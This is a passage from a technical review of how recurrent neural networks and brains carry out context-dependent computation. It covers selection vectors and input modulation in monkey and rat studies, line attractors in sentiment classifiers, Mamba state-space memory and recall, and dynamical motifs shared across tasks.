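Mante and colleagues could not have found input modulation in their network, because their method of linearizing it ruled this out from the start. Pagan, Valente and colleagues (2023), in *Brief technical note on linearizing recurrent neural networks*, explain why. We can describe a unit either by the total input it receives or by its output. Let W be the matrix of recurrent weights, D a diagonal matrix of the units' gains, and u the sensory input. The linearized update is then

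x → WDx + u for total inputs

r → DWr + Du for outputs

The two equations describe the same trajectories, since r = Dx near the fixed point. But u is the same in both contexts, while Du changes because context changes the gains. If a unit's gain is 1 in one context and 0.2 in the other, a pulse of size 1 raises its total input by 1 in both contexts, but raises its output by 1 in the first and by 0.2 in the second. Mante and colleagues described the network by its total inputs, and that description has to attribute every effect of context to the selection vector.

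The product s·i is the same in both descriptions, because their selection vectors differ by a factor of D that cancels the D in front of u. Only how much is attributed to inputs and how much to recurrent dynamics depends on the description. A claim that context changes the dynamics but not the inputs is therefore incomplete unless it specifies which variables it refers to. Outputs are the more natural choice for comparison with brain recordings, because electrodes detect spikes.

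*RNNs perform task computations by dynamically warping neural representations* (2025) analyses trained networks without using fixed points. It examines the curved surface on which a network's activity lies, and the directions in which each input moves the activity on that surface. At first, the directions for both inputs are partly aligned with the main input direction of the recurrent weights. Over time, the relevant input's direction becomes more aligned with it and the irrelevant input's becomes less aligned. The weights are fixed, so in this view the alignment changes because the inputs' effects on the activity change direction.

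Pagan and colleagues repeated the fixed-point analysis using outputs. They trained 1,000 networks of 100 units from different random starting weights and placed each one in the triangle. Most still clustered near the corner for selection vector modulation, so the original finding about trained networks held. To build networks that ordinary training does not produce, they then kept a trained network's recurrent weights and calculated new input weights that would give any mixture of mechanisms they chose. These networks also solved the task, and their averaged trajectories resembled the animal data just as well, wherever the networks lay in the triangle.

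This may be surprising, because the irrelevant evidence was clearly visible in the monkeys' prefrontal cortex. But only the part of an input along the selection vector has a lasting effect. Context can remove that part and leave the rest, which still shows up as a swing along the motion or color axis. In the table's example of indirect input modulation, the pulse has the same length in both contexts, so an experimenter who measured only the size of the response would see no sign of selection.

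The monkey data are therefore evidence against complete filtering before prefrontal cortex, but not against input modulation in general. Training a thousand networks didn't reveal the alternatives, because it kept producing similar solutions. Pagan and colleagues found them by working out the algebra first and then building networks to match.

### Timing the effect of single pulses in rats

Pagan and colleagues designed a task with pulses because the response to a single pulse, unlike averaged trajectories, can help locate an animal in the triangle. It gives the animal's position along one axis, from direct input modulation to the two slower mechanisms. A rat heard 1.3 seconds of very short tones at about 40 per second. Each tone came from the left or the right and was either low or high. In blocks of location trials, the rat had to turn toward the side that had played more tones. In blocks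 of frequency trials, it had to turn right if most tones were high and left if most were low. Most rats took two to five months to learn the task, and after that they adjusted within four trials of a rule change.

The researchers recorded 3,495 neurons in seven rats. Most were in the frontal orienting fields, a region often compared with the monkey frontal eye field, and the rest were in medial prefrontal cortex. Silencing the frontal orienting fields with light in three rats impaired their performance, so the region is needed for the task. The averaged trajectories looked much like the monkeys', and the neural activity again clearly reflected irrelevant evidence.

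Pagan and colleagues knew the exact time of every pulse, so they could use regression to estimate how one pulse changed each neuron's firing over the following 0.65 seconds. They projected this response onto the choice axis, then subtracted the response when the pulse was irrelevant from the response when it was relevant. This difference corresponds to the last column of the table. They fitted a straight line to it and used the slope as a summary. A flat line suggests direct input modulation, and a rising line suggests one of the slower mechanisms. In engineered networks, where they knew the true share of direct input modulation, the slope tracked that share.

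The slopes varied widely among the rats, although all of them performed well. A rat's slope for location did not predict its slope for frequency. A mechanism inferred from the average rat might therefore be wrong for many individuals, and in others it might be wrong for one of the two tasks.

The theory also predicts how a pulse's timing should affect behavior, if a rat's choice depends on the position of its neural state along the line when the tones end. A pulse just before the end has little time to relax. This doesn't matter with direct input modulation, because context has its full effect immediately. With either slower mechanism, context should make a large difference to early pulses and little difference to late ones, so late irrelevant tones should sway the rat almost as much as late relevant tones. The more steeply the neural difference rises after a pulse, therefore, the more steeply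 the behavioral difference should fall toward the end of the trial.

Pagan and colleagues measured the behavioral difference by estimating how much the evidence in each 50-millisecond interval influenced the choice in each context. The neural and behavioral slopes correlated at −0.73 across the seven recorded rats and two features (P < 0.01). The neural slopes came from pulses in the first half of the stimulus and the behavioral slopes from pulses in the second half, which makes a spurious correlation less likely. The correlation was −0.71 for each feature alone, but the evidence was weaker because each correlation used only seven points (P < 0.1).

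The result is impressive because the theory predicted a link between two measurements that otherwise have little obvious connection. It is still a correlation across 14 points from seven animals, and it concerns only the speed of selection. Pagan and colleagues acknowledge that they cannot separate changes in the selection vector from changes in the inputs, which would require estimating the selection vector in each context. They also note that recurrent dynamics too fast for their measurements would look like direct input modulation, but they consider this unlikely for most of the rats because the measured speeds varied smoothly from rat to rat.

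### Two models of the same monkey recordings

Soldado-Magraner, Mante and Sahani returned to the monkey data in *Inferring context-dependent computations through linear approximations of prefrontal cortex dynamics*. Instead of training a network on the task and comparing it with the recordings by eye, they fitted models to the recordings directly. A few latent variables x followed

x(t+1) = Ax(t) + Bu(t)

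and each unit's activity was a weighted sum of these variables. In one version, context could change the recurrent matrix A but not the input matrix B. In the other, it could change B but not A. The inputs u were the same in both contexts, and the researchers estimated them from the data, with a penalty on strong inputs.

To test the models, they left out each of the 36 combinations of motion and color in turn and predicted the activity for it. The two versions did equally well, while a model in which context could change only the starting state did much worse. Both versions did about as well as a more flexible model that didn't assume linear dynamics, so they probably didn't tie just because both fitted badly.

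The version with changing inputs needed only modest changes. In monkey A, irrelevant motion input was on average 38 percent weaker than relevant motion input, and irrelevant color input was 22 percent weaker than relevant color input. The input directions turned by about 33 and 25 degrees. Some studies of sensory areas have found attention effects of this size. The changes were small enough that the model's averaged trajectories still looked as if the inputs were stable, as the recordings had in 2013. Nonlinear effects within prefrontal cortex could also produce these changes, so they don't have to originate in sensory areas.

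Soldado-Magraner and colleagues then fitted both versions to a trained network whose sensory inputs, by design, did not depend on context. Both again fitted equally well, even though the version with changing inputs was wrong. That version had some suspicious features, including a very large number of latent variables and extreme amplification of some disturbances. Neither model of the monkey data had these features.

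The fits also suggest that prefrontal cortex is more complicated than the trained network. Between 35 and 55 percent of the dynamical modes in the models of monkey A were slow, taking more than 224 milliseconds to decay to 37 percent of their initial size, compared with 20 to 22 percent in fits to the trained network. In the fits to cortex, the relevant evidence first entered modes that rotated and decayed fairly quickly, then moved into slower modes that did not rotate. The trained network did not have these two phases. A single line attractor with a selection vector may therefore describe the late part of the decision fairly well but the beginning poorly.

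In simulations, disturbing the activity at the start of a trial clearly distinguished the model in which context changed the recurrent dynamics from the one in which it changed the inputs. Disturbances in several directions grew before they decayed in the first model, but decayed from the start in the second. A model that allowed both kinds of change fell in between. Briefly removing the motion or color evidence produced only subtle differences, so telling the models apart in an experiment would probably require stimulating the prefrontal neurons themselves, in many different patterns.

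Langdon and Engel (2025), in *Latent circuit inference from heterogeneous neural responses during cognitive tasks*, reached a more definite conclusion from the same recordings. They describe activity with a small circuit whose nodes stand for the task's contexts, sensory features and choices. An eight-node circuit fitted to a trained network of 50 units explained 96 percent of the variance in the network's activity. In this circuit, each context node inhibits the sensory nodes for the feature that is irrelevant in that context. When they altered the corresponding pattern of connections in the full network, its choices changed as the small circuit predicted.

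They found similar suppression in the monkeys' prefrontal cortex. They argue that regression axes like those of Mante and colleagues tend to pick out activity that is correlated with the evidence but has no influence on behavior. This would explain how irrelevant evidence could look strong in one analysis and suppressed in another. Pagan and colleagues place an idealized version of this circuit at the triangle's corner for indirect input modulation. Only the trained network was tested by altering its connections, and the evidence for the monkeys is again the fit of a model.

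### What the connections allow

The recurrent weights limit which mechanisms a network can use. Zhang, Feng and Min (2025) studied networks with low-rank weight matrices in *Elucidating the selection mechanisms in context-dependent computation through low-rank neural network modeling*. In the simplest case, the matrix has rank one, so W = mnᵀ/N for two vectors m and n and a network of N units. All recurrent feedback then depends on a single number, the activity along n, and drives the network in a single pattern, m.

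Such a network can solve the task, but it can't turn its selection vector. Described by its outputs, the network has the effective recurrent matrix DW = Dmnᵀ/N. Multiplying this from the left by nᵀ gives

nᵀ(Dmnᵀ)/N = (nᵀDm/N)nᵀ

so n is a left eigenvector whatever the gains in D are. Context can change the gains, but the selection vector always points along n. The network has to rely on input modulation instead, and this is what Zhang and colleagues found when they trained rank-one networks. The irrelevant input was still plainly visible in the averaged trajectories.

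They also built a rank-three network that uses only selection vector modulation. Each kind of evidence first affects an intermediate variable, which then affects the decision, and context changes the strength of this last step. In general, an input's total effect on the decision is

direct effect + (effect on the intermediate variable × effect of the intermediate variable on the decision)

In the earlier two-variable system, y is the intermediate variable. The motion pulse has a direct effect of 0.5 on x and an effect of −0.5 on y. In the color context, y acts on x with a strength of 1, so the pulse's total effect on x is 0.5 − 0.5 = 0. In the motion context, the strength is −1, so the total effect is 0.5 + 0.5 = 1.

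An intermediate variable should be detectable in the activity, because some units will respond most strongly between the pulse and the choice. Zhang and colleagues looked for such responses in 3,892 trained networks with no restriction on rank. The share of selection vector modulation had a correlation of 0.90 with the share of the transient pulse response that lay in these additional patterns, and of 0.92 with the effective number of dimensions in the recurrent weights. So pulses may help make the distinction that the rat study could not, if researchers examine the whole population response as well as its projection onto the choice axis.

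This measure works in trained networks because most of their activity serves the task. It became unreliable when Zhang and colleagues added activity that played no part in the decision, and brains probably contain a lot of such activity. They also built two networks with identical activity, one using input modulation and the other selection vector modulation. A researcher could not distinguish the two from recordings of activity alone, and would have to disturb the networks or examine their connections.

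## Accumulating evidence from text

A network that judges whether a restaurant review is positive also has to accumulate relevant evidence and ignore the rest, but its evidence consists of words from a vocabulary of tens of thousands. In 2019, Maheswaranathan, Williams and colleagues looked for the fixed points of recurrent networks that classify text. Their paper, *Reverse engineering recurrent networks for sentiment classification reveals line attractor dynamics*, describes a line attractor much like the ones Mante and colleagues had found in a network trained to judge moving dots.

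### A line of fixed points

Maheswaranathan and colleagues trained four architectures on three datasets: 500,000 Yelp reviews, 50,000 IMDB film reviews, and the Stanford Sentiment Treebank, which has 11,855 sentences from film reviews. The simplest, the vanilla RNN, recomputes its whole state at every word. The other three (the LSTM, the GRU and the update-gate RNN) have gates, which are numbers between 0 and 1 that control how much of the old state to keep. Each network reads one token (roughly a word) at a time, and a weighted sum of its units after the last token determines its classification.

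Their main example is an LSTM trained on Yelp reviews. Across 1,000 test reviews, two or three directions in state space accounted for about 90 percent of the variance in the network's activity. Words like "amazing" and "horrible" moved the state toward opposite ends of the region it occupied, and neutral words hardly moved it. When the researchers started the network from random states it had visited and gave it no input, it nearly came to rest within a few steps. They then searched for states that minimized the network's speed at zero input and found about 500 approximate fixed points. These lay along a curve that ran in the direction of the readout weights.

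Near one of these points, a linear approximation gives the effect of each word separately. A word x that comes k tokens before the end changes the final state by

λ₁ᵏ r₁(ℓ₁·Jx) + λ₂ᵏ r₂(ℓ₂·Jx) + …

Here J is the input Jacobian, which describes how a small change in the input changes the next state, and r and ℓ are the right and left eigenvectors of the recurrent Jacobian. The slowest mode had a time constant of about 1,000 tokens, and the next two had time constants of about 100 tokens. An average Yelp review has about 175 words, so by the end of the review the first word keeps about 84 percent of its effect in the slowest mode and 17 percent in the next two.

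Since λ₁ is almost 1, a word's lasting effect is roughly ℓ₁·Jx, wherever the word appears in the review. This is the same calculation as with the selection vector. Maheswaranathan and colleagues computed it for positive, negative and neutral words, chosen with a separate model that only counts words. At fixed points all along the line, the values for positive and negative words had opposite signs, and those for neutral words were near zero. The eigenvector r₁ pointed along the line, as expected if the network accumulates evidence there.

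The linear approximation predicted the next state with an error of about 10 percent when given the true state before each step. When it ran on its own, errors accumulated and it classified reviews much worse than the LSTM. A linear model trained from scratch was only about 3 percent worse than the LSTM, so the poor performance came from the approximation rather than from linearity itself. The line attractor therefore explains what the network stores and how words change it, but the linearized system can't replace the network. The researchers did not displace the state to test whether the classification would change as predicted.

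The same arrangement appeared in almost every combination of architecture and dataset. One exception was the vanilla RNN trained on Yelp, which had an unstable oscillation. The table gives the test accuracies, with a comparison to a bag-of-words model, which adds up a fixed weight for each word and ignores word order.

| Model | Yelp | IMDB | Stanford Sentiment |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bag of words | 93.37% | 88.53% | 79.74% |
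| Vanilla RNN | 92.96% | 87.08% | 78.09% |
| Update-gate RNN | 95.67% | 87.96% | 77.74% |
| GRU | 95.84% | 86.86% | 80.25% |
| LSTM | 95.05% | 86.93% | 80.09% |

On IMDB, the bag of words beat all four networks, which fits the idea that the networks mostly count positive and negative words. But on Yelp, the gated networks did about two points better than the bag of words, and counting along a line can't explain that advantage.

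### How "not" changes the words after it

The linear approximation adds up the effects of separate words, so it treats "not bad" as "not" plus "bad". The gated networks do better. When Maheswaranathan and Sussillo (2020) shuffled the words of the Yelp reviews in *How recurrent networks implement contextual processing in sentiment analysis*, the accuracy of their best network, a GRU, fell by about 4 points, to around the level of a bag-of-words model.

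A system with two variables is enough to show how a network can handle negation. Let x be the position along the line attractor, m the displacement away from it, and v the value of the current word, which is 1 for "good" and −1 for "bad":

x → x + (1 − 2m)v

m → 0.8m

The word "not" sets m to 1. If "good" comes next, it moves x by −1 instead of 1. With two neutral words in between, m decays to 0.64 and "good" moves x by −0.28. With four in between, the effect is positive again. On the line, m is zero, so a linear approximation there omits the product of m and v, which produces the negation.

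The GRU works in much the same way. Maheswaranathan and Sussillo measured how much each of the 10,000 most common words changed the network's input Jacobian, and therefore its response to the next word. Words with large effects included "not", "never" and "definitely", but also less obvious ones such as "two" and "worst". They all pushed the state off the line, and two directions accounted for 96.2 percent of the variance in its displacement. Negators pushed the state to one side of the plane formed by these directions, and intensifiers such as "extremely" pushed it to the other. Displacements in the two directions decayed with average time constants of 2.6 and 4.3 tokens, so a modifier affects only the next few words.

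To test whether the network needs this plane, the researchers removed the state's component in the plane after every token. The network then stopped responding properly to modifiers but still accumulated the values of ordinary words. This intervention makes the evidence for the modifier mechanism stronger than the 2019 evidence for the line.

The same plane explains why the network starts each review far from the line attractor. Its initial state acts like the word "extremely", so the first words of a review count for more. Removing the initial state's component in the plane lowered test accuracy by 0.17 points, or 68 reviews, while removing its component in a random plane made no difference.

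Maheswaranathan and Sussillo also built their explanation into a bag-of-words model by adding decaying effects for 400 modifier words and extra weight for the beginning and end of a review. Accuracy on Yelp rose from 93.57 to 95.63 percent, closing about 90 percent of the gap to the GRU's 95.84 percent. The vanilla RNN had no clear modifier plane and responded to "not awesome" much as it did to "awesome". In principle, vanilla RNNs could use the same mechanism as the GRU, so the researchers suspect that the difficulty of training them is the cause.

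### From a line to a simplex

A classifier with N classes computes a score for each one and picks the highest. Adding the same amount to every score doesn't change which is highest, so the network needs to store only N − 1 numbers. With two classes, it needs only one number, which it can represent as a position along a line.

We can also derive the shape for larger N. Suppose a word that favors class i adds 1 to score i. Subtracting the average change from all the scores leaves a vector with 1 − 1/N in position i and −1/N everywhere else. Doing this for each class gives N vectors of equal length that add up to zero, and the angle between any two has cosine −1/(N − 1). For three classes, this angle is 120 degrees, so the vectors point to the corners of an equilateral triangle. For four, they point to the corners of a regular tetrahedron, and in general they point to the corners of a regular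 simplex with N − 1 dimensions.

*The geometry of integration in text classification RNNs* (Aitken, Ramasesh and colleagues, 2020) reports these shapes in trained networks. Its first experiments used an artificial language with one evidence word per class and a neutral word. With N classes, for N up to 10, N − 1 dimensions accounted for more than 95 percent of the variance in the networks' states, and the slow points formed an approximate simplex. Networks trained on news articles produced a less regular triangle for three topics and a tetrahedron for four. The three-topic networks had two slow modes and the four-topic networks had three. These modes had time constants comparable to the length of an article, while activity in other directions decayed within a few tokens.

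The argument assumes the classes are mutually exclusive and otherwise unrelated. Star ratings are ordered, and a network that predicted one to five stars used two dimensions instead of the four that five unrelated classes would need. One direction roughly tracked whether a word was positive or negative, and the other tracked how intense it was. "Okay" was therefore evidence for three stars, and "horrible" had a different effect from several uses of "poor". When a text could have several labels at once, the network had to keep a separate total for each. With two emotion labels, its slow points formed a square, and N independent labels should give an N-dimensional hypercube.

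Aitken and colleagues could predict the number of dimensions from a table of how often each word occurred in each class. The number also depended on training, because a strong penalty on large weights reduced it and a weak one could increase it.

### Seven intents, three attractors

The simplex result fits less well when the texts are short commands. Sanchez-Karhunen and colleagues trained networks on SNIPS, a set of voice-assistant requests that fall into seven intents, such as playing music or checking the weather. If the simplex result held, seven classes should need six dimensions. In one comparison, 95 percent of the variance lay in four dimensions for the GRU and the vanilla RNN, and in five for the LSTM. A regular simplex would have only two-thirds of its variance in any four of its six dimensions, so these networks did not form one. The number of dimensions also changed with the sizes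 of the network's layers.

The fixed points also differed. A search from more than 25,000 states found a few separate attractors and saddles instead of a continuous surface. One GRU with 16 units had three attractors, three saddles with one unstable direction each, and one saddle with more than one. Yet its states at the end of each sentence formed seven well-separated clusters, one for each intent.

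If the search missed no attractors, this GRU could not keep seven answers apart indefinitely. But it doesn't need to, because it answers immediately after the last word of a short command. The state's position at that moment is enough to determine the answer, even if the state would later drift elsewhere. Counting attractors would therefore underestimate how many answers the network can distinguish.

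Sanchez-Karhunen and colleagues also studied ATIS, a set of airline queries in which almost 74 percent of the examples have the same intent. A GRU reached 93.7 percent accuracy overall but failed on many rare intents, and the geometry suggests two reasons. The final states for queries about meals, which had six training examples, did not form a separate cluster, and the network classified none of them correctly. Queries about flight numbers did form a fairly distinct cluster, but the readout weights for that intent pointed in a somewhat different direction from the cluster, and the network classified only a quarter of them correctly. Retraining the readout might fix the second problem but not the first, though the researchers did not test this. The test set also has only six queries about meals and eight about flight numbers.

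### Mamba's linear state

Most language models are transformers, whose stored record of the text grows with every token. State-space language models such as Mamba, which appeared in 2023, instead keep a recurrent state of fixed size. Each layer of a Mamba model updates its state by

h_t = A_t h_(t−1) + B_t x_t

and reads it out as C_t h_t. The input x_t is the layer's representation of the current token. The layer computes B_t, C_t and a positive number Δ_t, the selection gate, from x_t. The gate sets A_t = exp(Δ_t A), where the entries of A are negative constants, so each component of the state shrinks by a factor between 0 and 1. A large Δ_t erases most of the old state and writes the new token strongly, while a small one preserves the old state.

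If we fix all the inputs to a layer, every A_t and B_t becomes a known quantity. Applying the update repeatedly gives

h_t = (A_t ⋯ A_1)h_0 + Σ_k (A_t ⋯ A_(k+1))B_k x_k

where k runs from 1 to t, and the product is 1 when k = t. The layer is exactly linear in its state. If it starts from two different states and reads the same inputs, the difference between them after t tokens is the original difference multiplied by A_t ⋯ A_1. For the review classifiers, a similar formula was only an approximation near a fixed point. Here it holds everywhere, although the layer is not linear in its inputs, because they also determine A_t and B_t.

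Fixed points nevertheless reveal little about what information such a layer retains. If the input stays constant, each component of the state approaches a single value, Bx/(1 − A), regardless of where it started, and that value is zero when the input is zero. A fixed-point search would find one attractor for each constant input and no sign of a memory. In real text, the input and A_t change with every token, so how long the layer retains information about a word depends on which words follow it. If A_t = exp(−Δ_t) for some component, then after t tokens it keeps a fraction exp(−(Δ₁ + … + Δ_t)) of its original value. If Δ is 0.01 for 100 tokens, 37 percent remains. If Δ is 3 for one of those tokens, only 2 percent remains.

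The calculation is exact only within one layer. The layers above receive inputs that have passed through the state below and several nonlinear operations, so their A_t depends nonlinearly on the earlier text. Changing the state of the first layer changes the update rule of the second, and the full model is not linear in its combined state. This doesn't make fixed points more useful, however. If the same token repeats forever, the first layer settles, which gives the second layer a constant input, so it settles too, and so on up the stack. (Looped transformers are different, because they update their state repeatedly while the text stays the same.)

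One can instead use the products of A_t to estimate how much each token affects later outputs. *Controllability Analysis of State Space-based Language Model* (Mabrok and Zafari, 2025) does this with an Influence Score. The score for token k is the sum of the sizes of C_j(A_(j−1) ⋯ A_(k+1))B_k over all later outputs j, plus the token's immediate effect. The idea comes from control theory, where controllability describes how far inputs can steer a system's state. In three Mamba models with 130 million to 2.8 billion parameters, the average score was 6.3 to 11.4 times higher in the last third of the layers than in the first third.

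The other findings are harder to interpret. The abstract reports a strong bias toward recent tokens, but the results section reports more influence for early ones. The score also favors early tokens because it adds up their effects on more outputs. It treats A_t, B_t and C_t as fixed, so it leaves out any influence a token has by changing the gates in higher layers. Mabrok and Zafari did not test whether altering a high-scoring token's contribution would change the model's output.

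### Facts in a hash table

Another way to study this memory is to give a model a list of facts and test which ones it can retrieve. In associative recall, the model reads pairs of keys and values, then sees one of the keys again and has to produce its value. Koren, Ben-Kish and colleagues (2026), in *On the Recall Scaling Laws in Mamba*, worked out how a simplified Mamba layer does this. They removed the gates and nonlinearities and set A_t to the identity, so that nothing decays. For each pair, the layer then adds vkᵀ to its state matrix H, where v and k are vectors for the value and the key. A short convolution brings the key and value together by mixing each token with the one before it.

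To retrieve a value, the layer multiplies H by the vector q for the repeated key:

Hq = Σ vₙ(kₙ·q)

If the key vectors have length 1 and are at right angles to one another, only the matching term remains and retrieval is exact. This would take one dimension for each word in the vocabulary. The trained layer uses fewer dimensions, so different keys are only approximately at right angles. If two keys have a dot product of 0.1, querying with the first returns its value plus a tenth of the other key's value. Koren and colleagues compare the state to a hash table, a data structure that stores items at compressed addresses, because retrieval works as long as these errors stay small.

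For V words, N_f facts and a matrix with D × N entries, their theory predicts that a single query succeeds with probability

p ≈ Φ(√(ND/(N_f + N)) − √(2 ln V))

where Φ is the cumulative normal distribution. For 16 facts and 1,024 words, this gives about 19 percent when N and D are both 16, 81 percent when they are 32, and over 99.9 percent when they are 64. The required number of entries grows in proportion to N_f log V. Koren and colleagues prove that, at a given numerical precision, no recurrent model with a fixed-size state can do fundamentally better.

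The trained weights had the predicted structure. The state looked random, but when the researchers projected it back onto the vocabulary using the model's weights, the stored pairs reappeared as a table. Removing the convolution eliminated recall. The theory covers only the simplified layer, though full Mamba layers followed the same curve after the researchers fitted one constant. They reported the best of several training runs for each size, so the curves indicate what a layer can store rather than what training will reliably achieve.

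Without decay, every state of the simplified layer is a fixed point when the input is zero, so attractor analysis would not show whether the layer stores the right facts, the wrong ones or none. The hashing account identifies the stored facts and predicts when they will start to interfere with one another.

### Gates that open too late

*Beyond State Capacity* (Yarden, Ben-Artzy and Schwartz, 2026) tested whether capacity alone limits how well two Mamba-2 models, of about 7 and 8 billion parameters, retrieve a fact from text. The prompt named a person, then listed a phone book, then asked for that person's number. Accuracy fell as the phone book grew, although a model limited only by capacity should have had no difficulty, because it could ignore the other entries. Putting the word "target" in front of the right entry more than doubled the 8-billion-parameter model's accuracy on long phone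 books.

The extra word affected how strongly the selection gates opened for the right entry. Yarden and colleagues recorded the gate values for the number's ten digits in the version with the extra word, then inserted them into a run without the word. Accuracy rose almost to the level of the version with the word. The reverse swap lowered accuracy to the level of the version without it. Multiplying the gates for those ten tokens by a constant could make retrieval nearly perfect or nearly impossible. The models therefore have enough capacity to store the number and can read it out, but they often fail to write it strongly enough.

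The timing across layers helps explain why. With the marker, after one or two layers, a simple classifier could tell from a token's representation that the token belonged to the right entry. Without the marker, this took nearly 10 layers, and the gates took several more layers to reflect the difference. But replacing the gates helped most in the early and middle layers, including some where the representation already contained the information but the gates did not yet respond to it.

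A GRU computes its gates from its previous state as well as the current word, which is how "not" can change the effect of "good" within a single layer. A Mamba layer computes its gates from the current token's representation alone, so a distant name can affect them only if lower layers have carried its information into that representation. Yarden and colleagues suggest that this design may cause the delay, and that training may also contribute by rewarding predictions from nearby text. Their experiments do not separate the two explanations.

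## One network that switches between many tasks

Mante and colleagues' network had to answer one of two questions about the same dots, and a constant input indicated which. In *Flexible multitask computation in recurrent networks utilizes shared dynamical motifs*, Driscoll, Shenoy and Sussillo (2024) used the same kind of input to indicate which of 15 tasks a single network should perform. They asked whether such a network learns a separate mechanism for each task or reuses common parts across tasks.

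In the MemoryPro task, the network receives a direction on a circle, such as 90 degrees. The direction disappears for 0.2 to 1.6 seconds, and when a fixation signal drops to zero, the network has to output 90 degrees. MemoryAnti is the same except that the response has to be in the opposite direction, 270 degrees. Other tasks require an immediate response, a choice of the stronger of two stimuli, or a judgment about whether two successive stimuli match. Each task has its own rule input, which is 1 throughout a trial of that task and 0 otherwise. The rule inputs don't indicate which tasks are related, so the network can learn this only from training.

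### Following a fixed point from one input to another

Apart from noise, the inputs change only when one phase of a trial ends and the next begins, so each phase has its own set of fixed points. To compare two phases or two tasks, with inputs u₁ and u₂, Driscoll and colleagues used this procedure:

1. Hold the input at u₁ and search for fixed points.
2. Move the input toward u₂ in steps of 0.05, using u(α) = (1 − α)u₁ + αu₂, and repeat the search at each step.
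3. Run the network at each step and pick the fixed point closest to the state at the end of the phase.
4. Track the position of this point and the largest eigenvalue of its Jacobian.

If the fixed point moves smoothly and its stability doesn't change, the researchers conclude that the network uses the same fixed point for both inputs. A jump in position or a change in stability indicates a bifurcation.

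The earlier two-variable system, with an input u added to its second equation, shows why we need to track a fixed point's stability as well as its position. The system has a fixed point at (−1, u − 1/2) with eigenvalues −1 and 2u − 1. Suppose one task sets u to 0 and another sets it to 0.3. The point moves a little and remains an attractor, so the tasks share it. If the second task sets u to 0.7 instead, the point still moves smoothly, but its second eigenvalue rises from −1 to 0.4. The point stops attracting at u = 0.5, so it can hold a memory in the first task but not in the second.

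Driscoll and colleagues first applied the method to a network trained only on MemoryPro. The network receives the same input before the stimulus as during the memory phase, so both phases have the same fixed points: one in the center and a ring around it. The ring is an approximate ring attractor, a line attractor closed into a loop, which can store any direction. The network starts each trial at the central point. The stimulus pushes the state outward, and when it ends, the state settles at the position on the ring that corresponds to the stimulus direction. During the memory phase the ring lies at right angles to the readout weights, so the memory doesn't affect the output. When the fixation signal drops to zero, the ring rotates toward the readout and the network responds. A ring was present at every input between those of the memory and response phases, so both phases use the same ring.

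A second network learned both MemoryPro and MemoryAnti. While a stimulus was on, it had two stable fixed points with an unstable one between them. Changing the rule input shifted the unstable point, so the state moved toward one stable point in MemoryPro and the other in MemoryAnti. In both tasks, the network then used the same ring, where the state's position corresponded to the response direction. So in MemoryAnti, the network reverses the direction while the stimulus is on and then stores the response direction. The tasks still shared fixed points in noise-free networks almost ten times as large, so a shortage of units is unlikely to explain the sharing.

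### Motifs in the 15-task network

Driscoll and colleagues call such a reusable piece of dynamics a dynamical motif. It is the flow around a set of fixed points that carries out one computation under a given input. To find candidate motifs in a network trained on all 15 tasks, they measured how much each unit's activity varied with the stimulus in every phase of every task. They grouped units and phases with similar patterns of variation, then used input interpolation on selected pairs of tasks.

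| Motif | What it does | Examples of tasks that use it |
|---|---|---|
| Ring attractor | Stores a direction | Choosing the stronger of two successive stimuli, with either of two input channels |
| Two point attractors | Store which half of the circle a stimulus was in | Responding if two stimuli are in the same half, or if they are in opposite halves |
| Unstable point at a decision boundary | Pushes the state away from the border between the halves | The same two category tasks |
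| Rotation toward the readout | Turns a stored direction into a response | MemoryPro and MemoryAnti |

Not all tasks share motifs. DelayAnti requires a delayed response in the opposite direction, and ReactPro requires an immediate response in the same direction. As the rule input changed from one task's to the other's, the fixed point closest to the final state jumped to a distant location and its stability changed. Three other tasks (an immediate opposite response and two matching tasks) each had a phase unlike any phase of any other task.

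The evidence that tasks share a fixed point is stronger than the evidence that they don't, because the method tries only the straight path between two inputs. Driscoll and colleagues point out that a curved path might avoid the bifurcation. They also had to choose which fixed point to follow, sometimes from hundreds. For the category tasks, they chose the closest unstable point because it seemed more relevant than the closest stable one, though the tasks shared that one too.

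Whether two phases share a motif can also depend on the network. In the network trained on MemoryPro alone, the same ring served both the memory and response phases. Hazelden and Shea-Brown (2026), in *Center-Manifold Reduction of Learning at Bifurcations*, repeated the interpolation between these two phases in a network trained on 15 tasks, and found that the ring existed only near the memory input. At the response input, the network had a single stable fixed point, so it would lose the direction if the response phase lasted long enough.

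### Lesions and transfer

The network never receives the intermediate inputs during a task, so a smooth path between two fixed points doesn't prove that both tasks depend on the same part of the network. Driscoll and colleagues tested for this dependence by setting the output of a cluster of units to zero. Silencing a cluster that was active in delayed responses impaired only tasks with a delayed response. In MemoryPro and MemoryAnti, the stimulus-phase fixed points stayed roughly where they were, but the response-phase fixed points no longer rotated properly toward the readout. Silencing a cluster for "anti" stimuli left the fixed points of MemoryPro nearly unchanged. The paper plots the loss for each task instead of reporting an average, so its main result is which tasks were impaired.

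These lesions are good evidence that related tasks depend on the same units. The match between clusters and motifs is less exact, because the number of clusters depends on a threshold, and the researchers combined neighboring clusters for two of the six lesions. *Multitask computation through dynamics in recurrent spiking neural networks* adds the reverse test, keeping only one cluster active. The paper reports that a cluster's role in a task can vary considerably with the input channel that carries the stimulus.

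Driscoll and colleagues ran a transfer test to see whether a network can use old motifs for a new task. They trained networks on other tasks, froze all the weights, and then trained only the rule input for the new task, MemoryAnti. In a 256-unit network, this adjusts 256 numbers while the 65,536 recurrent weights stay fixed.

| Earlier training | Relevant motifs | Learning of MemoryAnti |
|---|---|---|
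| All 14 other tasks | Reversal and memory | Fast |
| DelayAnti and MemoryPro | Reversal and memory | About as fast and as accurate |
| DelayPro and MemoryPro | Memory only | Slow and variable |
| None | None | Much slower, or failed |

Two well-chosen tasks were therefore about as useful as 14. Among the networks without the reversal motif, one that did learn MemoryAnti acquired a new fixed point for the stimulus phase but reused the old memory ring. Its recurrent weights could not change, so the new rule input must have moved the network into a part of state space where the existing weights produced the right dynamics.

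The researchers then held out each task in turn. For nearly all tasks, what the network had already learned helped early in training. Final performance on the two matching tasks, which have unusual motifs, was worse than when a network could adjust all its weights. The immediate opposite response also has an unusual motif, but networks learned it easily either way.

A designer can also combine learned parts directly. *Sparsity-driven emergence of functional modularity in multitask neural networks* (2026) describes taking components for addition, multiplication and squaring from one trained network and linking them to compute a(a + b), without changing any weights. The researchers specified the order of the operations, whereas Driscoll and colleagues' networks had to find a suitable rule input through training.

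Something similar may happen in brains. Tafazoli, Bouchacourt and colleagues (2025), in *Building compositional tasks with shared neural subspaces*, trained monkeys to switch between three related tasks and found that the same subspaces of neural activity represented task information in more than one of them. Shared subspaces are consistent with reusable parts, but they don't show that the tasks share fixed points.

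### How much depends on training

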